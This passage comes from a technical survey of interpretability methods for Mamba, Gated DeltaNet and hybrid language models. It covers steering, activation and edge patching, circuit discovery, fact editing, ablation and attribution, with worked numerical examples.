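| Kept per token | After 10 tokens | After 50 tokens | After 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 7.7% | Almost nothing |
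| 0.99 | 90.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 99.0% | 95.1% | 60.6% |

In Gated DeltaNet, the decay gate plays the role of r, but its value varies by head and token. Later writes under similar keys can also erase part of the push. To predict how long a push lasts in a real model, a researcher would need to measure the gate values.

An attention layer keeps the steered token's key and value unchanged as more tokens are added. Their influence depends on how much weight attention gives them. If a layer weighted all tokens equally, the last token of a 100-token prompt would have a weight of 1/100 at first and 1/150 after 50 more tokens, or 67% as much. A later query that closely matches the key could raise this weight again.

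Steering every token of a prompt builds up a much larger effect. With r = 0.99, equal pushes at 500 prompt tokens add up to 99 times a single push, and about 90 times a single push remains after ten generated tokens. Steering only those ten generated tokens gives 9.6 times a single push. In an attention layer with equal weights, the 500 prompt tokens would receive 98% of the weight and the ten generated tokens 2%. Steering the prompt therefore has the larger effect in both kinds of memory, so Yap's result cannot distinguish between them.

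These figures cover only what the model retains in memory. Steering during decoding also changes the current token's vector directly, so it can affect the next prediction even if the model retains nothing from previously added steering vectors.

### Where, how often and how strongly to steer

The effect of a steering vector depends partly on the layer where it is added. The vector affects only later layers, so steering near the end of the model leaves few states and caches to carry the effect forward. The best layer also varies between models, so researchers need to search for it in each new one. When steering all tokens, Herbster and colleagues got their best results at layers 26 and 29 of Llama's 80 layers, but at layer 32 of the hybrid's 64.

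Steering the whole prompt is a better starting point for a lasting effect than steering only the answer. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, found that vectors trained to act on just a few prompt tokens outperformed vectors applied to the whole sequence on AxBench, a steering benchmark. In a recurrent model whose state decays quickly, the effect of steering a few tokens may fade unless the generated text sustains the behaviour, so the experimenter may have to steer again. Zhu and Zhu did not test recurrent or hybrid models. In agents with several turns, software that reprocesses the whole conversation before each turn rebuilds every state and cache without the steering vector unless the experimenter applies it again.

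Frequent steering can also damage the model's other abilities. Herbster and colleagues' fixed honesty vector lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by about 13 percentage points, while the mirror method lowered it by about 3.

Zhao (2026), in *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, steered the small hybrid model Qwen3.5-0.8B with a vector meant to make its answers more concise. This worked at strengths between about 0.3 and 1.0, but at higher strengths the answers became fragmented or empty. The average answer had 195 characters at a strength of 0.3, 145 at 1.0 and 42 at 1.5. Judged by length alone, the broken answers would look the most successful, so experimenters also need to check that the text makes sense.

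Reversing the vector made the answers longer, which is good evidence that its direction mattered. With the original vector, spreading the same total strength over several later layers shortened answers by an average of 18.6 characters more than steering at one layer. On the attention-only Qwen3-0.6B, the vector changed the internal measurements but had no significant effect on answer length (p = 0.22). Zhao's results don't suggest that hybrids are harder to steer, but two small models are too few for a general comparison.

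Researchers can also intervene inside the recurrent layer. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied selected activations in the recurrent part of Mamba and related models by a constant. They reported an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba, their procedure selected 668 of 768 candidates, so the intervention was much broader than "bottleneck" suggests. Unlike CAA, it aimed to improve general performance rather than target a particular behaviour.

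## Patching layers to find circuits and stored facts

Steering shows that a direction can change a model's behaviour, but not which layers produce that behaviour on an ordinary prompt. To find those layers, researchers use patching, which copies internal values from one run of the model into another. They are often looking for a circuit, the components that carry out a task and the connections between them.

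### Activation patching and edge patching

Activation patching uses three runs. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, illustrate it with a fact about a basketball player:

1. In the clean run, the model completes "Michael Jordan professionally played" with "basketball", and the researcher saves its internal values.
2. In the corrupted run, the prompt names Pelé instead, and the model answers "soccer".
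3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one internal value with the saved one.

The effect of the patched value is the share of the lost probability that it restores:

effect = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Each p is the probability of "basketball" in that run. If the three probabilities are 0.45, 0.1 and 0.8, the effect is 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5. Researchers also patch values from the corrupted run into the clean one to see how much each value disrupts a correct answer.

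Replacing a residual vector changes the input of every later layer. Edge patching is narrower, because it changes only what one layer receives directly from one earlier layer. For an earlier layer i and a later layer j, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso use

patched input_j = input_j − output_i + corrupted output_i

Suppose layer 5 receives (7, 4) in the clean run, including (3, 0) from layer 2, and layer 2 contributes (1, 2) in the corrupted run. Patching replaces layer 2's clean contribution with its corrupted one only in the copy that layer 5 reads, which becomes (7, 4) − (3, 0) + (1, 2) = (5, 6).

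The formula relies only on the running sum, so a researcher can replace layer i's output without knowing how the layer computed it. Like the logit lens, the formula would fail in a model that rescales the sum itself.

A 48-layer Mamba has 1,225 such edges, including those from the embedding and to the final output. In a transformer, researchers can locate an effect more precisely by giving attention and the MLP separate edges.

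### A circuit for naming the indirect object

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tested these methods on the 370-million-parameter Mamba, using a task that others first studied in the transformer GPT-2 Small. A typical prompt is "Friends Anna, Ben and Carl went to the park. Carl and Anna gave a ball to", and the correct next word is "Ben". The model answered correctly about 96% of the time. They corrupted each prompt by changing a name so that a different answer was correct.

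Several tests pointed to layer 39, counting from 0. Replacing a layer's input at one position at a time had the largest effects at layers 0 and 39, and setting a layer's output to zero also did the most damage at these two layers. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could remove about half of the other layers with little loss of accuracy, and they found similar robustness in GPT-2 Small.

They then searched for the layers that must pass information between tokens. They first gave the convolution in every layer corrupted inputs, which also corrupts the recurrence after it. Then they restored the layer that improved accuracy most, then the next, until accuracy reached about 90%. They repeated this for each combination of prompt template and corruption.

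Layers 39 and 15 appeared in every resulting set, and layer 39 was always the first restored. Layer 0 was absent from 82% of the sets, so its importance in the earlier tests probably comes mostly from processing each token in place. The procedure is only a rough test of communication between tokens, since it also corrupts each token's own path through the convolution. Other experiments confirm that information moves between tokens at layer 39, but the role of layer 15 is still unclear.

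The most convincing evidence about layer 39 comes from editing names inside it. For each name and each place in the prompt, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged 50 to 100 of the vectors that enter the layer's recurrence. To turn one name into another, they subtracted the old name's average and added the new one's:

u ← u − mean(old name) + mean(new name)

This changed which name the model preferred in more than 95% of cases. The result suggests that the layer represents names as directions. Steering relies on a similar assumption about the residual stream.

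Averages from the first three names in a prompt were interchangeable, but they worked much worse for the fourth and fifth, which are repeated names. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso infer that an earlier layer had already marked the repetition by passing information between tokens. The convolution in layer 39 could not have done this alone, because it reaches only two tokens back. Its weight for the third token back is always zero, probably because of a bug in Mamba's training code.

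Layer 39 then writes the information required for the answer at the last token position. Corrupting its output at any other position made almost no difference.

### Finding the circuit automatically

Patching 1,225 edges one by one is slow, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every edge from gradients:

score = (corrupted output_i − output_i) · g_j

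The difference in brackets is the change that edge patching would make to layer j's input. The gradient g_j approximates how much a small change to that input affects the model's preference for the right name. To make the estimate more accurate, they averaged it over several partial patches. They then ranked the edges and searched for the smallest set that kept accuracy at 85%.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso pruned the result further with ACDC, a slower method that tests edges individually, using separate edges for the parts inside each layer. The remaining circuit was 88% accurate on new prompts. They also ran a version of the attribution method that scores each token position separately, and layer 39 stood out again. When they deleted all of that layer's outgoing edges except those at the last token, accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

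These results show that automatic circuit discovery works on at least one recurrent model and one task. They do not fully explain how the model performs the task, because the methods find connections without identifying what each component does. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso do not establish what the layers before 39 contribute or how later layers decode the answer.

### The induction circuit

Induction is the ability to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting B after A B … A. In a transformer, this usually takes two attention layers. A head in the first layer copies information about A to the position of B, and a head in the second layer uses that information to find B when A appears again.

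Wang and colleagues traced the same ability in Mamba-130M by path patching, which limits the routes by which a replaced value can affect the output. They used 128 random sequences for each condition and placed the two As between 8 and 128 tokens apart. Replacing the state of layer 17 just before the second A lowered the score of B by 8.1 to 10.2 points, compared with 0.7 to 2.0 points for layer 20. Most other layers had little effect, although layer 12 reached about 2 points at the two longest distances.

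The convolution in layer 17 combines A and B, and the layer stores the result in its state. When A appears again, the layer uses it to retrieve B. Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same algorithm.

The steps are similar, but they are not equally visible in the residual stream. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models to read 32 key-value pairs and return the value for one key. They corrupted the key in the list, then restored the clean residual vector at a single token before the second layer.

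| Model | Clean | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the final query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |

The figures are probabilities of the correct answer in the widest models. In the attention model, the stream at the value token holds the link between key and value after the first layer, so restoring the stream there recovers the correct answer. Mamba links the key to the value and retrieves the value within one layer, so the stream between layers contains the retrieved value at the query but not the link.

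Mamba failed at this task when its short convolution was missing or covered only the current token, but succeeded when the convolution covered two tokens. On a harder task in which keys and values need not be adjacent, however, Mamba without convolutions learned a two-layer mechanism like that of attention. A circuit found in Mamba-1 may therefore look different in recurrent models that lack the convolution, such as Mamba-3.

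### Information that arrives one token late

Both Mamba studies found that the layer writes a token's information into its state at the next position. If a name is followed by "went", the layer writes the name into its state when it processes "went". Wang and colleagues call this "off-by-one".

Their measurements show where the shift happens. They patched layer 17 with values from a prompt in which A or B was different, and the table gives the resulting change in B's score. The second A came eight tokens after the first.

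| Patched value | Token changed in the prompt | Patched at A | Patched at B | Patched one token after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the convolution | A | −8.27 | −0.88 | 0.04 |
| Input to the convolution | B | 0.00 | −9.11 | 0.26 |
| Input to the recurrence | B | 0.00 | 0.00 | −9.69 |

The convolution moves the information that matters for B from each token's own position to the next one. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso confirmed this for layer 39 by separately patching the convolution's weights for different offsets. The important offset was the one that brings in the previous token, so the shift happened in that layer, not an earlier one.

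Patching the recurrence only at the name will show no effect, so a researcher may wrongly conclude that the layer does not use the name. The large effect appears one token later, at "went", and may be wrongly credited to that word. Patching the residual stream before the layer avoids both errors, because the convolution has not yet moved information between positions. For values inside the layer, it is safest to patch every position.

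The shift also matters when a researcher copies a state between prompts. If the researcher copies it right after a name, the name may be only in the convolution's store of recent inputs and not yet in the state. Afendulev and colleagues avoid this problem in hybrids by copying that store together with the state.

Neither group could explain why the shift occurs. They found it in two small Mamba-1 models, so it may not occur in Gated DeltaNet, even though that layer also has a short convolution.

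### Where Mamba stores facts

Patching can also show where a model recalls a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues traced this step in transformers to MLP blocks in the middle layers, at the tokens that name the subject (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*). Pure Mamba models have no separate MLP blocks, so Sharma and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds in Mamba-2.8b, using the transformer Pythia-2.8b for comparison.

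Across 400 facts, restoring the residual stream in Mamba had strong effects at the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the later layers. The effect at the last prompt token jumped to 1.0 after layer 46. Transformers show strong effects in the same two places.

The parts of a Mamba layer have less distinct roles than those of a transformer layer. In Pythia, MLP outputs matter at the subject but not at the end of the prompt. In Mamba, the output of the recurrence matters only at the end of the prompt, like attention in GPT models. No part of the Mamba layer has a strong effect only at the subject. The gate comes closest, but its effects are very weak.

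### Editing a fact without an MLP

Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes a fact by altering one weight matrix. It treats the matrix W as a memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key. The key k is the matrix's input at the subject's last token. Gradient descent finds a value v that makes the model give the new answer, for example that Emmanuel Macron is the president of England. The simplest change that makes W return v for k is

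W ← W + (v − W k) kᵀ / (kᵀ k)

The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row. It doesn't change the output for any key perpendicular to k. Gated DeltaNet makes the same correction to its state when both its gates equal 1, but ROME permanently changes a weight matrix. ROME also tries to limit changes to unrelated facts.

In a transformer, W is the output matrix of an MLP block. Sharma and colleagues tried three replacements in Mamba: W_in, which feeds the convolution and recurrence, W_skip, which feeds the gate, and W_out, which writes to the residual stream. They edited 2,000 facts at each layer and combined three measures into one score:

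- efficacy, whether the new answer becomes more probable than the old one
- generalisation, whether this also holds for rephrased prompts
- specificity, whether similar subjects keep their correct answers.

Editing any of the three matrices gave high scores in a range of early and middle layers, but W_out worked best overall. Edits to W_in generalised poorly in early layers, and edits to W_skip suddenly became less effective at some middle layers. Scores for both W_skip and W_out fell after about layer 43. This drop fits the tracing results, since by that point the model has largely finished using the subject's position.

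Tracing alone would not have identified the best matrix to edit. Editing W_out was more reliable, although W_skip seemed the better choice because the gate's effects are concentrated at the subject, as an MLP's are, and its output does not pass through the recurrence in its own layer.

Sharma and colleagues plot the success of their edits layer by layer for Mamba and Pythia. They conclude that edits to Mamba's W_out succeed over a range of layers, much as edits to the MLP matrix do in Pythia. The results support a broad similarity between the models, but not a claim that either is easier to edit. The efficacy measure is also lenient, because the new answer need not be the model's top prediction.

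In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues replaced the computation from the subject's vector to the answer with a linear function fitted on five examples. The function recovered more than half of the facts for 10 of 26 types of relation in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. It did badly in both models on relations with many possible answers.

### Removing attention or recurrence from hybrids

In hybrids, circuit research can also show how attention and recurrent layers divide the work. The simplest test is to remove all layers of one type. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, did this with two small hybrids and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text:

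| Model | Intact | Without recurrence | Without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7.6 | 268,337 | 625 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 5.6 | 295 | 17.7 |

The Qwen comparison is uneven because it removes 18 recurrent layers but only six attention layers, along with their MLP blocks. Falcon-H1 allows a fairer test because each of its 36 layers has both mechanisms in parallel, and Borobia and colleagues removed one while keeping the other and the MLP. Removing either mechanism still reduced accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 57% to about chance, so the model needs both.

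Borobia and colleagues also compared removing Qwen's six attention layers with removing six random layers. Average perplexity was 66 times as high with random removal, but this difference reflects the importance of layer 0 more than the model's ability to work without attention. One of the five random trials removed layer 0, and its perplexity reached 204,370. The other four averaged about 350, which is lower than the 625 without attention.

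Bae and colleagues trained a 12-layer hybrid with 350 million parameters in which the weighting of Mamba and attention in each layer was learned. The model learned to weight Mamba more heavily in the early layers, especially the first, and attention more heavily in layers 6 and 7. This result also comes from only one small model, but the finer-grained experiments on Qwen3.5 showed a similar order.

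### Recurrence builds the query and attention looks it up

Zeng and colleagues removed the recurrent output from three consecutive layers of Qwen3.5-9B at a time, leaving attention and the MLP blocks in place. The task was again to find one of eight key-value pairs. Removing the recurrent output from the first three layers cut accuracy from 100% to 1%. Replacing these layers with a linear map applied to each token separately restored accuracy to 100%, so for this task the layers mainly re-encode individual tokens. They do more in ordinary text, where the same replacement raised perplexity from 10.6 to 44.7.

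Removing the recurrent output of layers 16 to 18 had no effect on accuracy, although transplanting it from another prompt redirected almost every answer. The removal reduced the next attention layer's (layer 19's) attention to the correct entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but later attention layers made up for the loss. A researcher who only tested removal would conclude that the task does not need layers 16 to 18, and would miss that they normally determine which entry the model retrieves.

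Patching one layer at a time would also have missed this, because transplanting the output of any single layer from the group never changed the answer. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's search for individual layers worked because one layer dominated their task, which may not be true in larger hybrids.

Zeng and colleagues tested what the group contributes by recomputing attention at layer 19 with either the query or the keys taken from a run without the group. Attention selected the right entry in only about half of the prompts with the altered query, but in all of them with the altered keys. The recurrent layers therefore build the query that attention uses to look up the value.

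This division is not specific to Gated DeltaNet. Zeng and colleagues replaced the corresponding layers of two Granite 4.0 hybrids, which use Mamba-2, with layers from Qwen3.5. They fitted linear maps between the two models' vectors without retraining either model. Accuracy was 92% and 94%, compared with at most 1% when they removed the layers without replacing them.

The work spreads over more layers as Qwen3.5 models grow. In the table, a group is three consecutive recurrent layers.

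| Model | Groups that set the query | Accuracy after removing them | Answers redirected by transplanting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 6% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 41% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 94% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 92% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 34% | 75% |

The 9B model's accuracy is lower here than in the main experiment because the table averages over three prompt formats. In the two largest models, no single group could redirect the answer, so researchers who study these models need to patch combinations of layers, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

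### Facts from the cache, manner from the state

Afendulev and colleagues studied what the KV cache and the recurrent state each carry over from an earlier context. They gave a model two contexts, each with its own dictionary and instruction about which language to use. They then combined the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from the other and asked a question. In Qwen3.5-4B, every answer used the value from the cache's context and the language from the state's context.

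The table sets these results beside those of their test with only one memory, which covered retrieval as well as language:

| Model | Retrieval, cache only | Retrieval, state only | Language, cache only | Language, state only | Mixed memories, answer split as expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89% | 0% | 1% | 70% | 100% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 64% | 0% | 1% | 79% | 99% |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 99% | 0% | 1% | 72% | 94–96% |
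| Kimi-Linear-48B | 94% | 0% | 0% | 77% | 98–100% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 85% | 0% | 25% | 41% | 71–72% |

Exact retrieval depended on the cache in all nine hybrids tested. The state controlled the manner of the answer less consistently. In Falcon-H1-34B, the split between cache and state was much weaker for language, and the cache alone preserved an assigned persona better than the state alone (33% versus 18%).

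Afendulev and colleagues deleted the state before the model read the question, so the recurrent layers could then build a new query from the question, and attention could use it to search the intact cache. The retrieval results are therefore compatible with Zeng and colleagues' finding that recurrent layers determine what the model retrieves.

Afendulev and colleagues also found a software fault that can invalidate such experiments. Many implementations use a restored recurrent state only if the next input is a single token. If a researcher supplies several tokens at once, the software starts again from an empty state without warning, so the restored state appears to carry no information. In one model, restoring the state did not change the vocabulary scores at all until they fed in the question one token at a time, after which the largest change was 12.1.

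## Following information between tokens without attention maps

Patching can identify the layers that matter for a prediction, but researchers often want to know which earlier tokens supplied the information. In an attention layer, they can start from the attention weights, which form a table with a row for each token that receives information and a column for each token it comes from. A recurrent layer blends information from earlier tokens into a single state and doesn't compute such a table.

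Hybrid models still have attention maps in some layers, but these maps do not show what the recurrent layers do. Zeng and colleagues found that retrieval needs the recurrent layers too.

### The table hidden in Mamba's recurrence

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed how to calculate an equivalent table for Mamba. Take one channel of a Mamba-1 layer. Let u_j be the input to the recurrence at token j, and let a_m = exp(Δ_m A) be the decay factors at token m. The state starts at zero, so the first two updates give

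h_1 = Δ_1 u_1 B_1

h_2 = a_2 ⊙ Δ_1 u_1 B_1 + Δ_2 u_2 B_2

Each earlier input remains a separate term, multiplied by all the decay factors that came after it. Reading the state with C_i then gives

y_i = M_{i1} u_1 + M_{i2} u_2 + … + M_{ii} u_i

M_{ij} = C_i · (a_{j+1} ⊙ … ⊙ a_i ⊙ Δ_j B_j)

M_{ij} is the weight of the input at token j in the output at token i. C_i acts like a query and Δ_j B_j like a key, but the product of decay factors between tokens j and i has no counterpart in standard attention.

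Suppose the state is a single number, the layer writes and reads at full strength, and the inputs are 10, 4 and 2. The layer keeps 0.9 of the old state at token 2 and 0.5 at token 3.

| Reading token | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | 10 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | – | 13 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 | 8.5 |

The output at token 3 consists of 4.5 from token 1, 2 from token 2 and 2 from token 3. This division is exact because the recurrence adds the same terms.

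Attention weights are never negative and sum to one, but Mamba's equivalent weights can be negative and have no fixed total. Mamba also has far more tables of these weights. Each layer of the 370-million-parameter model has one table for each of its 2,048 channels, while an attention layer has one per head. Ali and colleagues average over the channels to draw a single map for a layer, so positive and negative weights can cancel.

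In a comparison of maps from Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, the maps were similar, and links between distant tokens appeared mainly in deeper layers. This is weak evidence that the two models' mechanisms behave alike, because their maps were rescaled differently and the signs of Mamba's weights were dropped.

Ali and colleagues' tests on image classifiers gave mixed results. When they blacked out the pixels that the raw maps ranked highest, the Mamba classifier was less accurate than the transformer, as expected if its maps are good. But it was also less accurate when they blacked out the lowest-ranked pixels. They suggest that the Mamba classifier may simply be more sensitive to missing patches.

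### What the table leaves out

The table describes only the recurrence, not the convolution before it or the output gate after it. Because of the convolution, the column for token 20 can contain information from tokens 17 to 20. Even a large weight has little effect if the output gate is nearly closed.

Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, added these steps to the table. For each channel, they multiply four matrices whose rows and columns are token positions:

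H = G M P K

K contains the convolution weights, P the scaling from the SiLU function, M the original table and G the output gate. They derived similar tables for Mamba-2, RWKV and Griffin, another recurrent design. The RWKV table ignores the token shift in the values.

The importance of each part was measured on a Mamba image classifier by comparing the region each map highlighted with the true outline of the object. The score is the area where the two regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together.

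| Parts included in the map | Overlap |
|---|---|
| All | 62.5% |
| All except the SiLU function | 62.4% |
| All except the output gate | 55.8% |
| All except the convolution | 50.6% |
| Recurrence only | 53.2% |

The convolution mattered most, since adding the gate and the SiLU function without it gave a slightly worse map than the recurrence alone. The improvement on text was smaller. On science questions, the full table improved one deletion score by about 2% and another by 10% to 13% over the original.

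Even the full table is valid only for the input that produced it, because the model computes the gates from the text. Attention weights also depend on the text, but changing one token has a more limited effect on them within a layer. If token 5 changes, token 9's attention weight on token 2 changes only because token 9's weights must sum to one. In Mamba, token 5 sets a decay factor that multiplies every later token's weight on every earlier token. In the example above, token 3 halved what remained of tokens 1 and 2, but the table shows only the lower weights on those tokens and not their cause.

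### Cutting one connection at a time

Researchers can test whether a connection matters by setting its entry in the table to zero. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, adapted this method from attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues had developed for transformers. To stop token i from reading token j, they remove one term from the output:

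y_i ← y_i − M_{ij} u_j

In the example, cutting the link from token 1 to token 3 reduces the output from 8.5 to 4. Token 2 still receives information from token 1, and that information could then pass to token 3 in a later layer.

Endy and colleagues used 672 facts that all the main models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They stopped the last token from reading one group of tokens and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. A model may spread a connection over several layers, so they cut it in nine consecutive layers at once and moved this window through the model. They tested Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2 models of several sizes, and the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba.

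| Tokens hidden from the last token | Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject ("Beats Music") | Clear drop in late-middle layers | Clear drop in late-middle layers | Clear drop in late-middle layers |
| Relation ("is owned by") | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Large drop in the earliest layers, fading later |
| First token | Little effect | Little effect | Clear drop |
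| The last token itself | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Little effect | Little effect |

The most reliable result is that information flows from the subject to the last token. This appeared in every model, including several versions of Llama 3 and Mistral that Endy and colleagues tested as a check. Nearly all of these transformers also depended on the first token, which supports the view that this dependence comes from attention.

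The difference in relation tokens is less certain, because the knockout leaves the convolution in place. If the convolution carries some information about the subject to the next position, part of the effect that Endy and colleagues measured at the relation tokens may come from the subject.

Hiding the last token from itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. Endy and colleagues leave the cause to future work. They acknowledge that knockout puts a model in an unnatural condition, so a change in probability does not always mean that the model lost specific information. In the smallest Mamba models, the window covers 37.5% of the layers, and narrower windows gave results closer to those of the larger models.

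Mamba's structure also allows knockout by channel. Endy and colleagues ranked the channels by how slowly their state decays, based on their learned weights. Blocking information flow from the subject to the last token in the slowest third of channels had almost the same effect as blocking it in all channels, while blocking it in the fastest third had little effect. This is partly expected, because a channel whose state decays quickly retains little information about a distant subject. The ranking is also approximate, because the actual decay depends on the step size that the layer computes at each token.

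### Dividing up a prediction with the gates held fixed

Knockout needs a new run for every connection. Attribution methods instead divide one prediction among the input tokens. A simple one, gradient × input, multiplies each input by the slope of the output at that point. The resulting shares add up to the output in a purely linear layer, but not in a layer with a gate that depends on the input. For example, if the input is 3 and the layer multiplies it by a gate equal to the input, the output is 9. The slope is 6, so gradient × input assigns the input 18, twice the actual output.

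*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) corrected this by changing the backward pass, which computes the slopes. It treats the decay, write and read parameters of the recurrence as constants, along with the sigmoid part of each SiLU function. For the output gate, it treats half of the product as constant, which reduces the 18 in the example to 9.

They tested the resulting rankings by masking words and recording the score of the predicted class. A good ranking produces a large gap in score between masking the least relevant words first and masking the most relevant words first. For Mamba-2.8B on film reviews, the gap was 1.157 with MambaLRP and −0.043 with gradient × input, which was no better than a random ranking (0.007). In a separate test on film reviews, the full method scored 1.978. The score fell to 0.577 without the rule for the recurrence, but only to 1.721 without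 the rule for the output gate.

In these results, fixed gates work better than ordinary gradients. Changes in the gates may still matter, because a local slope can poorly predict the effect of removing a whole word.

Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, also keep the gates at their recorded values, but they calculate a separate vector T_i(x_j) for what token j contributes to a layer's output at token i. This allowed them to adapt three scores from work on transformers:

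- The first is the length of the contribution vector.
- ALTI measures how much the total size of the layer's output shrinks when the contribution is removed.
- ALTI-Logit multiplies the contribution by the unembedding direction of the predicted token, then traces it back through earlier layers and adds up the results.

ALTI-Logit relies on the residual stream, where each layer's addition to the running sum contributes separately to the final score. In Mamba, the main obstacle to separating token contributions is the SiLU function after the convolution, because the SiLU of a sum differs from the sum of the SiLUs. If two tokens each contribute 1, the layer computes SiLU(2) = 1.76, but SiLU(1) + SiLU(1) is only 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso accept this error in existing models. They also retrained a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 without this SiLU, which made the decomposition exact and left translation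 quality almost unchanged (83.3, compared with 83.4 on the COMET scale).

They evaluated the methods on two tasks where the right connections are known. In the first, small models copied a string of 50 tokens, and a higher average precision means the map picked out the copied tokens better. In the second, Mamba-1 translated German into English, and a lower error means the map agreed better with human word alignments.

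| Method | Copying, Mamba-1 | Copying, Mamba-2 | Alignment error, 130M | Alignment error, 370M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues' table | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | – | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| LATIM, vector length | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| LATIM, ALTI | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| LATIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

ALTI-Logit did well on copying but worse than MambaLRP on alignment. Vector length had the lowest alignment error, but the comparison favours it because its figure comes from the best single layer, while MambaLRP and ALTI-Logit combine all layers. The figures for ALTI and the original table also come from the best single layer. Word alignment is only a rough standard, because other words in the sentence may be useful to the model.

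The maps helped explain a weakness of Mamba-2. When a text contained four keys, each with a different number, the 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the right number 64.4% of the time for the first key but 31.8% of the time for later ones. The vector-length maps showed the models concentrating on the first key.

### Two ways to remove a token from Gated DeltaNet

Unlike Mamba, Gated DeltaNet also erases old values. Unrolling the update that Hatamizadeh and colleagues give for this layer still produces a table, with one weight per head for each pair of tokens:

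M_{ij} = β_j q_iᵀ G_i G_{i−1} … G_{j+1} k_j

G_m = α_m (I − β_m k_m k_mᵀ)

The output at token i is the sum of M_{ij} v_j over all tokens j up to i. Pitorro and Treviso suggest that their method could extend to DeltaNet, but did not test this. The table of M_{ij} values can be calculated for DeltaNet, but its entries are harder to interpret than Mamba's.

Suppose each key has two entries and each value is a single number, so the state is a pair of numbers. Let α = 0.9 and β = 1. Token 1 leaves the state at (5, 0). Token 2 has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 2, and the layer processes it as follows:

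1. The decay gate reduces the state to (4.5, 0).
2. The new key currently returns 0.6 × 4.5 = 2.7. The layer erases 2.7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.62, 2.16), which leaves (2.88, −2.16).
3. The layer writes 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which gives (4.08, −0.56).

A query of (1, 0) now reads 4.08. According to the table, 2.88 of this comes from token 1 and 1.20 from token 2. But the effect of removing token 2 depends on what the researcher removes:

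| Change at token 2 | What the query reads |
|---|---|
| None | 4.08 |
| Set the value to zero, which removes only the write | 2.88 |
| Set β to zero, which removes the write and the erasure | 4.50 |
| Set β to zero and α to one, which also removes the decay | 5.00 |

Token 2 appears to raise the reading by 1.20 if the researcher removes only its value, but to lower it by 0.42 if they also remove its erasure. The first figure measures how much of the output consists of token 2's value. The second compares the output with what it would have been if token 2 had only faded the memory. A knockout that sets a table entry to zero gives the first figure, so it can make a token appear to support a prediction that the token weakens overall.

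Whether to remove the decay is also a question in Mamba, but the erasure can do more than shrink old content. Before token 2, a query of (0, 1) would have read nothing from token 1. After token 2, it reads −2.16, because the erasure left a negative entry in the second position.

Gated DeltaNet-2 has separate erase and write gates, so a researcher could switch off either operation alone. In the example, switching off only the erasure would give 4.5 + 1.2 = 5.7.

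### Letting the gates change

Holding the gates fixed can hide the effect of a token that influences the output only by controlling the memory. Suppose token 1 writes 10 into a one-number state. Token 2 writes nothing but makes the layer keep only 0.1 of the state, so the output is 1. A neutral token would have made the layer keep 0.9. Holding the gates fixed attributes the whole output to token 1 and none to token 2. But replacing token 2 with the neutral token would raise the output from 1 to 9, so token 2's effect is −8.

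An attribution method that allows both tokens to change needs a rule for dividing their joint effect. In a reference run with no content at token 1 and a neutral token 2, the output is 0. Restoring token 1 first adds 9, and then restoring token 2 subtracts 8. In the opposite order, restoring token 2 adds nothing, and then restoring token 1 adds 1. Averaging the two orders gives +5 for token 1 and −4 for token 2, which add up to the actual change of 1.

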